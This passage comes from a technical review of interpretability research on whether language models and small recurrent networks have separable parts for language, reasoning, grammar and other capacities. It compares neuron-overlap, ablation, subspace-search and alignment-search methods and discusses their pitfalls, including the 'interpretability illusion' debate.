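Han and colleagues point out that longer lists necessarily overlap more, but chance accounts for only about a quarter of the 10.2% overlap in the last row. The most important neurons are fairly specific to one domain, and many of the moderately important ones serve several domains.

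They then tested whether tasks depend on each other's neurons. While the model did one task, they replaced the activity of the neurons on another task's list with the activity those neurons had on the alternative version of the first task. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they didn't.

| Domain (number of tasks) | Loss from neurons of other tasks in the domain | Loss these neurons cause in other domains | Loss from other domains' neurons |
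|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning (20) | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language (8) | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical reasoning (9) | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning (9) | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The results for language and formal reasoning form a clear double dissociation. AlKhamissi and colleagues could not show a similar one, because a model without their language units could not read the questions. Han and colleagues' language neurons probably have a narrower role. The team found these neurons at the point where the model chooses between forms such as "boy" and "boys", and a model can get that choice wrong while still understanding the sentence.

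In one example, researchers asked Qwen2.5-32B how heat affects a rubber band. When they disabled its language neurons, the model made grammatical errors but got the physics right. When they disabled its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatically but drew the wrong conclusions.

The social result is the weakest. Disabling other social tasks' neurons hurt performance on social tasks only about twice as much as disabling neurons from other domains, and neither comparison of within-domain and cross-domain losses was significant (p = 0.07 and 0.15). The nine tasks also cover much more than theory of mind, including emotions, who is whose boss, and whether an action is moral. Only one asks directly about a belief. In that task, Ali is in a bakery and sees a candle either inside or outside it, and the model says whether he believes or doubts that the candle is in the bakery. Ali's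 belief is always true, so the model can answer from the candle's location.

The study also leaves out attention heads. In the mechanism that Prakash and colleagues described, attention heads retrieve what a character believes, so some of the parts that a model uses to process beliefs may not be among the neurons that Han and colleagues compared.

### Near-duplicates, misleading activity and shared vocabulary

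The averages give formal reasoning a lot of weight because its 20 tasks form 190 pairs, while the other three domains have 100 pairs in total. If each domain counts equally, the average overlap within domains falls from 12.9% to 11.4% and the average loss from 25.9 points to 19.1, but the contrast with other domains remains large.

The effect of including nearly identical tasks is harder to judge. Eight of the formal tasks cover four kinds of calculation, each in digits ("132 - 129 =") and in words. Three of the eight language tasks test whether a noun agrees with "this" or "these". Overlap between such similar tasks could easily account for much of a domain's average. For example, if the 36 pairs of arithmetic tasks overlapped by 50%, the other 154 formal pairs would need to average 5.8% to produce the reported 14.2%.

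Near-duplicates alone could also make the test with shuffled labels significant, because shuffling would scatter the arithmetic tasks across the four domains. But Han and colleagues report that mathematics shares substantially more neurons with code than with physical reasoning, which suggests that the domain isn't only a collection of near-duplicates. An average that left out pairs of tasks of the same type would show how much sharing remains without them.

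The physical and social tasks may also share neurons because some of their questions have a similar format. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template, in which the model sees two solved examples before the question. Three social tasks use a similar one. If the physical tasks share more neurons with these three than with the other social tasks, format explains some of the overlap.

The size of the losses depends on the replacement. Activity from the alternative version of a question points towards a different answer, so it misleads the model as well as removing information. In Qwen2.5-32B, the team repeated the experiment with average activity, and the within-domain losses dropped sharply:

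| Domain | Loss with misleading activity | Loss with average activity |
|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 |
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 |

Losses across domains were at most 1 point when the neurons were held at their average activity, so the division between domains still holds. But the model depends on these neurons much less than the headline figure of 25.9 points suggests. It can do most of the tasks almost as well when these neurons carry no information, presumably because other neurons carry the same information.

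To test whether the materials alone could produce the pattern, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis in GPT-2-small, which does well on the linguistic tasks but not on the others. Overlap was 2.7 times as high within domains as across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. When they excluded the linguistic tasks, the ratio in GPT-2-small fell to 1.6. They conclude that the division appears only in models that can do the tasks.

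This does show that the materials don't produce the result in every network. But GPT-2-small usually gave the same answer to both versions of a reasoning question, and attribution patching relies on differences between them. When those differences are small, the method may pick neurons that have little to do with the task, which would make their overlap low. GPT-2-small is also at least 190 times smaller than the other models. A closer comparison would follow one large model through training and check whether the domains separate as its accuracy rises.

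Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary. For example, social questions mention people and feelings, and physical ones mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues tried to recover the four domains from four measures of how similar the questions were. They scored each grouping with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance. Neuron overlap scored 0.78, while the best measure of the wording, which compares the meanings of whole sentences, scored 0.39.

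Tasks from the same domain still overlapped more when a regression controlled for similarity of wording. The effect was much smaller when the regression controlled for sentence meaning (a coefficient of 0.14) than with the three simpler measures (0.38 to 0.47), so topic may explain a good part of it. The controls also cover only the questions, but many of the arithmetic and code tasks have numbers as answers, and neurons that raise the scores of numbers in general could be important for all of those tasks.

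### Different kinds of grammar

If grammar were a single capacity, different grammatical rules should use the same parts of a model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* tested this with 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, the team contrasted correct sentences with incorrect ones and listed the top 1% of block-output units. They then reported what share of their units each pair of lists had in common. Random lists would share 1%.

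The team's lists were reliable, since two lists made for the same phenomenon from different sentences shared between 63% and 95% of their units. Lists made by splitting correct sentences into two arbitrary groups shared only about 1%, so the method wasn't finding the same unusual units every time.

Different phenomena shared much less, with agreement the main exception. Different kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other grammar. Within one kind, rules for agreement between nouns and words such as "this" shared 69% of their units, and rules for subject-verb agreement shared 40%. No unit was on all 67 lists in any model.

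These figures resemble Han and colleagues' averages of 23% within domains and 6% across them. The two studies chose parts differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the parts used for two grammatical rules can overlap as little as those used for grammar and arithmetic. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test some form of agreement, which may be why their language domain looks unified.

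Some of the units that different kinds of agreement share may respond to any unexpected word. The team replaced nouns or verbs in correct sentences with others of similar length and frequency, which made the sentences odd but still grammatical. The units that responded to this change made up 13% of the agreement units. This is close to the 15% that some kinds of agreement share, and higher than the overlap between agreement and other grammar.

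Disabling the units for a phenomenon lowered accuracy on new sentences of the same kind by 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 points for random units. Across models, the loss ranged from 0.8 points in DeepSeek-LLM-7B to 20.9 in Gemma-3-4B. This shows that some models rely on the units for a phenomenon. Showing that two kinds of agreement depend on the units they share would require disabling only those shared units and testing both kinds of agreement.

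The team also compared the units that the Gemma model uses for subject–verb agreement in different languages. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared 72% of their units, while Tamil and Breton shared none. Among 57 languages, those with more similar grammar shared more units. Related languages also tend to have similar words, so part of this overlap may come from vocabulary.

### Modules without task labels

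All three studies start from tasks that the researchers chose, and the choice may create the groups. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, avoided this by letting an algorithm group neurons and texts together. They recorded the activity of neurons in three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on a varied collection of instructions. The algorithm divides the neurons into groups $U_1, \dots, U_K$ and the texts into matching groups $S_1, \dots, S_K$ so as to maximise

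$$\xi \times \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

Here $\xi$ is the average activity of neurons on the texts in their own group. The second factor keeps the groups from becoming very unequal. With two groups, it equals 50 when the values of $|U_k||S_k|$ are 50 and 50, but only about 2 when they are 99 and 1. The algorithm moves one neuron or text at a time to whichever group raises the total most, and stops when no move raises it.

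The resulting modules corresponded to recognisable kinds of text, such as programming, mathematics and writing. With more modules, the categories became finer, and "writing", for instance, divided into creative, formal and professional writing. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier identified a text's category from the average activity of 20 modules with 82% accuracy. It did nearly as well (80%) with modules from a standard clustering method.

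The modules that Yu and colleagues call decoupled are separate largely because the method assigns each neuron to exactly one module. The second factor also makes the method less likely to find one large part that serves everything and a few small specialised ones, which is roughly the arrangement the other studies suggest. The evidence concerns which neurons are active together, so the classifier's success, like a probe's, doesn't show that the model needs a module to process that module's type of text. Disabling one module at a time would test this.

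### Why the studies disagree

| | Hanna and colleagues | Han and colleagues | Agreement study | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 2 to 8 billion | 24 to 123 billion | 1.5 to 7.2 billion | 1.5 to 7 billion |
| Material | 10 linguistic and reasoning tasks | 46 tasks in four domains | 67 grammatical phenomena | Instructions without task labels |
| Parts compared | Mainly edges | Feed-forward neurons | Block-output units | Neurons |
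| How they chose parts | Estimated effect, until the circuit recovers 85% of performance | Estimated effect, top 0.1% | Difference in response, top 1% | Activity; every neuron gets a module |
| Main result | Language and reasoning separate by faithfulness, not overlap | Four domains separate by overlap and by damage | Agreement shares units, most other grammar doesn't | Neurons group by type of text |

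The number of parts on each list probably explains much of the disagreement between Hanna and colleagues and Han and colleagues. A circuit must contain nearly everything a task requires, including parts that many tasks use, whereas a list of the top 0.1% contains only the neurons with the largest effects. In Han and colleagues' results, the division fades as the lists grow. Hanna and colleagues' circuits of whole components contained around a quarter of the model, and their circuits of single output entries were similar in size, so overlap should reveal little separation.

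The choice of tasks also affects how coherent a group looks. Hanna and colleagues' reasoning group includes recalling capitals and comparing years, which have little in common, so a domain with eight kinds of sums is bound to look more coherent. Their linguistic group is also more varied, since only two of its five tasks test agreement.

Model size is a weaker explanation. Among Han and colleagues' six models, the ratio of within-domain to cross-domain overlap didn't rise with size: it was 3.5 in the 24-billion-parameter model, 5.9 in one with 32 billion and 4.3 in the largest. Models with fewer than 8 billion parameters might still differ from all six. Running the same 46 tasks on smaller models that can do them would test this.

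The two studies' results agree more on performance than on counts. Both studies found that the parts used for one linguistic task matter more for other linguistic tasks than for reasoning. Two methods therefore support a division between choosing grammatical forms and reasoning. Only one study supports a division between social reasoning and other kinds of reasoning, and it was that study's weakest result.

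### Interference as a cause of specialisation

Neuroscientists sometimes explain specialisation in the brain as a way to save energy, because a brain uses less energy when only a few of its neurons are active at a time. Han and colleagues note that this can't explain specialisation in a language model, because training doesn't penalise activity. They propose instead that separate neurons prevent tasks from interfering with one another.

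The first is interference while the model processes a text. To predict the end of a detective novel, a model may need to reason about motives, alibis and the path of a bullet at the same time. If the same neurons represented all three, the signals could get mixed up.

The second is interference during training. When training on task A changes the shared weights by a small step, the loss on task B changes by approximately

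$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\, g_A \cdot g_B$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step and $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients of the two losses. If the gradients point in opposite directions, the product is negative and task B gets worse. In the simplified model from Nguyen and colleagues, task A needs a coefficient of 0, task B needs 2, and the shared coefficient settles at 1. A training step on task A with $\eta = 0.1$ moves it to 0.8. Task A's error falls from 1 to 0.64, but task B's rises from 1 to 1.44. If each task had its own coefficient, the step would not affect task B at all.

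The same formula predicts when tasks should share neurons. If two tasks have gradients that point in similar directions, training on one also improves the other. This could explain why sums written in digits and sums written in words use overlapping sets of neurons, while arithmetic and social judgements mostly use different ones.

Han and colleagues argue for this explanation but don't test it. Tasks may instead use different neurons simply because they require different computations. Separation can also arise when tasks don't conflict. Csordás and colleagues trained networks that learned addition twice, with few weights in common, although both sums required the same operation. A network could also avoid interference without separate neurons, by representing two signals as different patterns of activity across the same neurons.

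One could test whether interference causes specialisation by measuring how much the gradients of many pairs of tasks conflict early in training. If it does, the pairs that conflict most should share the fewest neurons at the end of training, even among pairs whose tasks are equally similar in wording and format.

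## Capacities spread over many units: evidence from subspaces

Two capacities can use the same neurons and still be separate, if each relies on its own pattern of activity across them. The lists of neurons important to each capacity would then be identical, and disabling any one neuron would harm both. To separate them, researchers look for subspaces, which are sets of activity patterns, and disable those instead of neurons. But a layer has infinitely many subspaces, so a search may also find one that fits the hypothesis but that the network doesn't normally use.

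### Distributed representation, mixed selectivity and superposition

A representation is distributed when many units together carry one feature, such as whether Tom saw Mia move his keys. A unit has mixed selectivity when it responds to several features or tasks. Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has units. The three often occur together but don't have to. For example, if ten units all carry the same feature and nothing else, the representation is distributed but no unit has mixed selectivity.

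Superposition forces directions to overlap. Suppose two units represent three features, with directions 120 degrees apart. A later layer that reads one feature gets 1 if that feature is active, plus −0.5 for each other active feature. This works well enough if the features are rarely active together. Removing one feature's direction also weakens the other two, whose readings fall from 1 to 0.75.

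Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) point out in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that none of these terms settles whether two capacities are separable. Rotating a layer's activity can spread two independent computations over every neuron while leaving them separable. But a distributed representation may also have no separable parts.

### Two functions on the diagonals

Let $a$ be +1 if Tom saw the keys move and −1 if he didn't, and let $b$ be +1 if the subject of the current sentence is plural and −1 if it is singular. Two units carry both:

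$$u_1 = a + b, \qquad u_2 = a - b$$

Later layers recover the features as $a = (u_1+u_2)/2$ and $b = (u_1-u_2)/2$. The output depends on the sign of the recovered value and is random if that value is zero. The representation is distributed and both units have mixed selectivity, but there is no superposition, because there are as many units as features.

| Removed | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | Value read for $a$ | Value read for $b$ | Accuracy on $a$ | Accuracy on $b$ |
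|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $a+b$ | $a-b$ | $a$ | $b$ | 100% | 100% |
| Unit 1 | 0 | $a-b$ | $(a-b)/2$ | $(b-a)/2$ | 75% | 75% |
| Unit 2 | $a+b$ | 0 | $(a+b)/2$ | $(a+b)/2$ | 75% | 75% |
| Direction (1, 1) | $b$ | $-b$ | 0 | $b$ | 50% | 100% |
| Direction (1, −1) | $a$ | $a$ | $a$ | 0 | 100% | 50% |

Without unit 1, the network is right whenever $a$ and $b$ differ. When they are equal, both readings are zero and it has to guess, so it gets three quarters of the answers right overall. Removing the direction (1, 1) means subtracting the average of the two units from each. That average is $a$, so the network loses all its information about Tom but none about grammar. A researcher who disabled only single units would conclude that the two functions can't be separated.

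A rotation can align one axis with each function here because their directions are perpendicular. Suppose instead that $u_1 = a + b$ and $u_2 = b$. Removing $a$ alone changes only unit 1, while removing $b$ alone subtracts the same amount from both units. These two directions are 45 degrees apart, so no rotation can align an axis with each. But the linear map $z_1 = u_1 - u_2$, $z_2 = u_2$ recovers $a$ and $b$ separately.

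### How researchers find a subspace

If a researcher knows which feature to look for, the simplest method is to fit a regression that predicts the feature from a layer's activity. The fitted weights define a direction. As with a probe, finding such a direction shows that the layer contains the information, but not that the network uses it.

Distributed alignment search, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, looks for a direction by its effect. The researcher states a hypothesis about an intermediate step, such as "the model works out whether Tom saw the move, and then names a container". The search then takes two stories, runs the model on the first, and replaces part of its activity $h$ with the corresponding part of the activity $h'$ from the second:

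$$h_{\text{new}} = h + VV^\top (h' - h)$$

The columns of $V$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1, and multiplying the difference by $VV^\top$ keeps only the part that lies along them. If the hypothesis predicts "drawer" after the swap and the model still outputs "bowl", gradient descent adjusts $V$ while the model's own weights stay fixed. After training, the researcher measures interchange accuracy, the share of new pairs on which the model outputs the predicted answer.

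In the two-unit network, a first input with $a = b = 1$ puts the units at (2, 0), and a second with $a = b = -1$ puts them at (−2, 0). Copying unit 1's value from the second input into the first changes both features. Copying only the part of the activity along (1, 1) gives (0, −2), from which the network reads $a = -1$ and $b = 1$, so only the belief feature, $a$, has changed.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a small network in which the search found a structure that swapping single neurons had missed. Given two pairs of objects, the network had to determine whether the objects matched in both pairs or differed in both, rather than matching in only one. It computed the two comparisons separately, but only in representations distributed across neurons.

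Sparse autoencoders don't need a hypothesis. An autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of directions from a long learned list, usually longer than the number of units:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{minimising } \Big\| h - \sum_i f_i\, d_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$$

Here $d_i$ is a direction, $f_i \ge 0$ is how active it is, and the second term pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. The method can separate features in superposition and may find features that nobody thought to look for. But it finds single features, and a capacity such as inferring beliefs could use hundreds of them. Researchers can't tell from the list which features work together or whether the network depends on them. They would still have to choose a set, disable it, and test several capacities. Saha and colleagues make a similar distinction between finding interpretable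 features and showing that two computations can fail independently.

### Recurrent networks trained on many tasks

The clearest evidence for separate subspaces comes from small recurrent networks. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues (2019) trained such networks on many of the tasks that neuroscientists give to animals. As Saha and colleagues recount the study, it compared how much each unit's activity varied during two tasks:

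$$\text{FTV} = \frac{\text{Var}_A - \text{Var}_B}{\text{Var}_A + \text{Var}_B}$$

This fractional task variance is 1 for a unit that varies only in task A and −1 for one that varies only in task B. In networks that used the softplus function, whose output is always positive, the units formed clusters that specialised in different tasks, and disabling a cluster had selective effects. Units in networks that used tanh, whose output runs from −1 to 1, did not form such clusters. Yang and colleagues suggested that methods that analyse the whole population's activity might suit the tanh networks better.

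Saha and colleagues followed this up with networks of 256 units trained on 11 tasks. They concentrated on two tasks with nothing obvious in common. In "Anti", the network responds in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in "DM1" it reports which of two stimuli is stronger. A fractional task variance above 0.5 or below −0.5 means that a unit's variance in one task is more than three times its variance in the other. This was true of 74% of units in the softplus network but only 30% in the tanh network.

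The team then looked for separate parts with increasingly flexible maps:

1. A reordering of the units, which tests whether the two tasks use different units.
2. A rotation, which tests whether they use perpendicular subspaces.
3. An invertible linear map, which allows the subspaces to meet at other angles. A limit on the map's condition number, the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest, stops it from magnifying tiny differences.

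Every reordering is also a rotation (or a mirror image of one), and every rotation is an invertible linear map, so each test includes the one before it. The team trained each map so that one block of the transformed activity was enough for task A and another was enough for task B. The rest of the activity formed a residual. They then set one block to zero at every time step, converted the activity back, and let the network continue.

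They scored the result with a double-dissociation index:

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \min(s_A, s_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\big)$$

Here $s_A$ is the accuracy task A loses when its own block is removed, and $c_A$ is the accuracy it loses when task B's block is removed. $s_B$ and $c_B$ are the corresponding losses for task B. The index is the smaller of the intended losses ($s_A$ and $s_B$) minus the larger of the unintended ones ($c_A$ and $c_B$). In the two-unit network, removing units gives 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, and removing the diagonal directions gives 0.50 − 0 = 0.50.

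| Map | Softplus network | Tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| Units, assigned by task variance | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

A search for a better assignment of units raised the tanh network's index only to 0.08. Its two tasks therefore depend on different parts of the activity, but those parts don't coincide with sets of units. Driscoll and colleagues had proposed something similar in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (2024).

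In practice, the index can only reach about 0.8, because a response counts as correct if it falls within 36 degrees of the target, so a damaged network that pointed in random directions would still score 20%. The softplus network nearly reaches this limit. The team may have raised the scores a little by keeping whichever version of the maps produced the largest selective losses during training, but they measured the index itself on separate trials.

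### When the index is zero

With the same maps, the team found almost nothing for tasks that share a computation. The table gives the highest index among all the linear maps they tried.

| Pair of tasks | Relation | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti and DM1 | Nothing in common | 0.704 | 0.472 |
| DM1 and the same task with a delay | The second adds memory | 0.052 | 0.000 |
| DM1 and a version with a distracting second input | The second adds selection | 0.048 | 0.002 |

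This is reassuring because it means the search doesn't split every pair of tasks. But a network can have separate parts even when the index is zero. Suppose one subspace compares the stimuli and another stores them. Disabling the comparison subspace lowers performance on both tasks by 60 points, while disabling the memory subspace lowers performance by 60 points on the delayed task only. The index is 0.60 − 0.60 = 0, even though the memory subspace serves just one of the tasks. For the same reason, the index would be zero for beliefs and object tracking if questions about beliefs depend on tracking.

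Shared subspaces also appear in brains. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (2025), Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks and found that the same subspaces represented the relevant information in more than one task.

In a second experiment, Saha and colleagues trained ten tanh networks on a task in which a cue tells the network to report either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus. Rotations failed here too, and only linear maps separated the two. These are the average accuracies:

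| Disabled | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Residual | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended losses are 36.4 and 31.4 points, and the unintended ones are 3.6 and 2.6, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This is larger than it looks, because guessing between the two possible answers to each question gives 50%, so the index could hardly exceed 0.37. Without the residual, the networks lose about 15 points on both tasks, so they also rely on shared activity.

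The experiment also found information that the networks didn't need. A regression found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion well ($R^2 = 0.77$) and another that did so for colour, but removing either changed accuracy by less than half a point. The networks evidently used more of their activity than the single best direction for reading out the answer.

### Content, style, syntax and meaning

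Saha and colleagues applied the same three kinds of map to larger networks that recognise images or predict text. They tried to separate an image's content from its artistic style in the image models, and a sentence's syntax from its meaning in the language models. They trained the maps on matched examples. For example, two pictures of the same scene in different styles should be close together in the content subspace, and two pictures of different scenes in the same style should be close together in the style subspace.

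According to the abstract, these functions "dissociate under subspace ablation", but the methods section describes a different test for these models. The team took a new image or sentence, found its nearest neighbours in each subspace, and checked what those neighbours had in common with it. They didn't disable a subspace and measure what the model could no longer do. In the discussion, they name such behavioural tests as a natural next step.

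The table shows results for Swin-Base, an image model, and GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. The image scores are ratios. A style ratio of 16 means neighbours in the style subspace shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. A language score is 0 if both subspaces retrieve the right sentence equally often and 1 if only the intended subspace ever does.

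| Map | Style ratio | Content ratio | Syntax score | Meaning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering of units | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

These results concern the information in the subspaces, so they support the claim that different subspaces *respond* to syntax and meaning. They don't establish whether the model needs one subspace to choose grammatical forms and another to get the facts right. The retrieval test also closely resembles the maps' training, which pulled matching examples together, because the test checked whether new matching examples were close. Reordering the units achieved little, which is a bit surprising. The success of the more flexible maps is harder to interpret, because added flexibility helps any map fit. Paraphrases also tend to share words, which could explain some of the separation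 by meaning.

### A direction that only seems to carry a feature

A swap along a direction can produce the predicted answer even if the network never uses that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion, and show it in a network that copies a number $x$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$$

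Unit 3 carries the number to the output. Unit 1 also holds the number but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning that it could affect the output but is always zero.

Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and swaps in activity from a run on 5, along the direction (1, 1, 0). The units are at (1, 0, 1) in the first run and (5, 0, 5) in the second. The swap adds the average difference of the first two units, which is 2, to each of them. This gives (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap produces this output by using the variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one, which makes it look as though the network keeps its number along this direction when it does not.

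Ablation can mislead in the same way. Removing the direction (1, 1, 0) from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1) and gives an output of −1 + 1 = 0. The network now fails on every number except zero. But setting units 1 and 2 to zero, which removes the whole plane containing this direction, leaves (0, 0, 1) and gives an output of 1, so the network loses nothing. The damage from the first ablation is spoofing, because it gives unit 2 a value that the unit otherwise never takes. A researcher can catch the mistake by also disabling a larger part that contains the subspace.

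Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2-small on the task with two names, where the model needs information about whether the repeated name came first or second. They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries this information, first among the neurons of the ninth feed-forward layer and then in the running sum after that layer. The 3,072 neurons feed into only 768 entries of the running sum, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the neurons' activation space can't affect anything later. The table shows how far each swap reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one, and how often the answer changed.

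| Swapped | Neurons: lead lost | Neurons: answers changed | Running sum: lead lost | Running sum: answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All activity | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| The direction found | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Swapping one direction among the neurons reduced the lead by nearly half, but swapping all the neurons slightly increased it. Most of the single direction's effect also disappeared when the researchers removed its disconnected part. The direction in the running sum passed both checks. Later components can between them read every direction in the running sum, so "connected" there means readable by the three heads that retrieve the name. The running-sum direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction those heads are most sensitive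 to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

The team could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the feed-forward layer's weights with random ones. A random layer hasn't learned anything about names, so the effect must come from the layer's geometry and from what the rest of the model does with its output. The illusion may also explain Peter Hase and colleagues' finding that researchers can edit a fact in layers that don't seem to hold it, since an edit can open a similar route through the model.

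### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that activity naturally varies in disconnected directions, so a sound representation will often have a disconnected part too. In their example, even unit 3 of the small network fails the check. They calculate that a swap along the connected part of its direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2), moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

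This calculation depends on the length of the vector, but a swap along a subspace shouldn't. Makelov and colleagues define theirs as a swap along the subspace that the connected part spans. With the vector scaled to length 1, the swap gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5, so unit 3 passes. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) also passes. Because the network has a single output, the connected parts of all directions differ only in length, so the example can't show whether the check works. The check does distinguish directions in GPT-2-small's feed-forward layer, which has hundreds of connected dimensions.

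Their objection to the size of the effect is stronger. The swap among the neurons changed only 4.2% of answers, which they would count as finding nothing. They also note that the lead can halve without any real change in behaviour, as when a probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. The shift in this experiment was larger, because the average lead corresponds to odds of about 33 to 1 and losing 46.7% of it leaves roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that three such components together could change the answer. Still, a researcher who required high interchange accuracy would not have claimed to find anything in this layer.

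In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues searched for a direction that changes one fact into another, training and testing on the same single pair of facts. Wu, Geiger and colleagues fairly object that such a direction may only produce one particular answer. The experiment on names doesn't have this problem, because its test sentences used new names, places and wording.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues also found the information in a direction in the running sum, with an interchange accuracy of about 70%, and almost none of it in the feed-forward layer. In the same block, they found it spread over the attention heads. No single head's output gave an accuracy above zero, and the two most important heads together gave less than 20%, but the attention layer's whole output gave 48%.

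Whether or not we call a direction illusory, a successful swap along it isn't enough to show that the network normally uses it. Searching in the running sum helps, because everything that passes between blocks at that token goes through it. As another safeguard, *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) proposes choosing subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible instead of those with the largest effect. An illusory direction separates signals that normally change together, so this method should avoid it.

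### How flexible the map can be

Restricting a search to linear maps doesn't rule out the misleading direction, because it is a single direction. Allowing non-linear maps makes the problem far worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it, there is a map that matches the two.

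The two most important assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activity, and that for every possible answer, each layer has some activity that produces it. An unrestricted map can then identify the input from the activity, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and write in activity that produces that answer. Because the map computes the answer, the network only has to keep its inputs distinguishable and turn the new activity into an output.

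The theorem doesn't establish whether researchers could learn such a map from limited data, so Sutter and colleagues tested this on the task with two names, using several Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A flexible non-linear map gave perfect interchange accuracy for models with random weights. It also worked for small trained models that couldn't do the task. They computed these scores on examples they hadn't used to learn the map, so holding back examples of the same kind doesn't answer the objection.

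Linear maps, by contrast, came close to perfect accuracy in the 410-million-parameter model only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. On the comparison task with two pairs of objects, simpler maps also improved gradually during training, while the most complex one exceeded 80% accuracy in a random network.

Allowing only linear maps therefore makes the test much more informative, but it also assumes that networks represent features linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model using a non-linear representation in its computation, although small recurrent networks that repeat sequences do. The restriction seems a reasonable default for language models, but it may miss non-linear representations, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide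 how complex a map to allow.

### Controls for a flexible search

Saha and colleagues tested whether their linear maps could create a separation that wasn't there. In the networks that reported motion or colour, maps trained on the true answers had an average index of 0.261. Shuffling the answers lowered the index to 0.010, and random maps that stretched the activity by the same amounts scored 0.0009. In the image model, the method also failed to separate two functions that can't be independent, the exact content of a picture of a digit and which digit it shows.

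These controls make it unlikely that the maps can separate arbitrary labels, but they are weaker evidence that training produced the separation. Unlike shuffled labels, style and content are related to the input even before training. An untrained image model might keep colours and shapes in separable subspaces simply because they differ in the pixels, and an untrained language model could place paraphrases close together because they share words. Saha and colleagues' controls don't include retrieval tests on networks with random weights, which would show how much of the separation was there before training.

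An untrained copy would be of little use as a control for the recurrent networks because it has no accuracy to lose. This control is also less important for the ablation results, because the linear map only determines what to remove, and the network must then use its own weights to perform the task it can still do.

The strength of the evidence also depends on how unevenly the map can stretch the activity. A rotation has a condition number of 1, but some of the maps for the image models reached about 10,000. Such a map can magnify a difference that is tiny compared with the rest of the activity. The separation also appeared with much lower condition numbers, and those results are more convincing.

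The most useful control for claims about a capacity would be to test on tasks that played no part in the search. Saha and colleagues used new trials, images and sentences, but tested for the same distinctions they had trained the maps to find. In their networks, one could find a subspace with DM1, then disable it while the network makes the same comparison on its other input. If the subspace supports comparison, the network should fail at both tasks.

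Researchers could use questions about Tom and his keys to find a subspace that seems to support theory of mind, disable it, and test the model on mislabelled bags, irony and what a character wants. If the model did worse only on stories about moved objects, the subspace would support that type of question rather than theory of mind in general.

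## Tests on systems whose structure is known

Nobody knows in advance whether a language model has a part for reasoning about beliefs, so researchers can't check a claim to have found one. They can check claims about the parts of a system that somebody designed, such as a computer chip, a small network built for the purpose, or a model trained to keep an ability in chosen weights.

Researchers can estimate a method's error rates only on networks where they already know whether a dedicated part exists. These rates determine how strongly a positive result supports the existence of such a part. Suppose a method reports a dedicated part in 80% of the networks that have one, but also in 40% of the networks that don't. A positive result is then twice as likely if the part exists, so someone who thought the odds were even should now think they are two to one in favor. If the method never gave a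 false positive, the same result would prove that the part exists.

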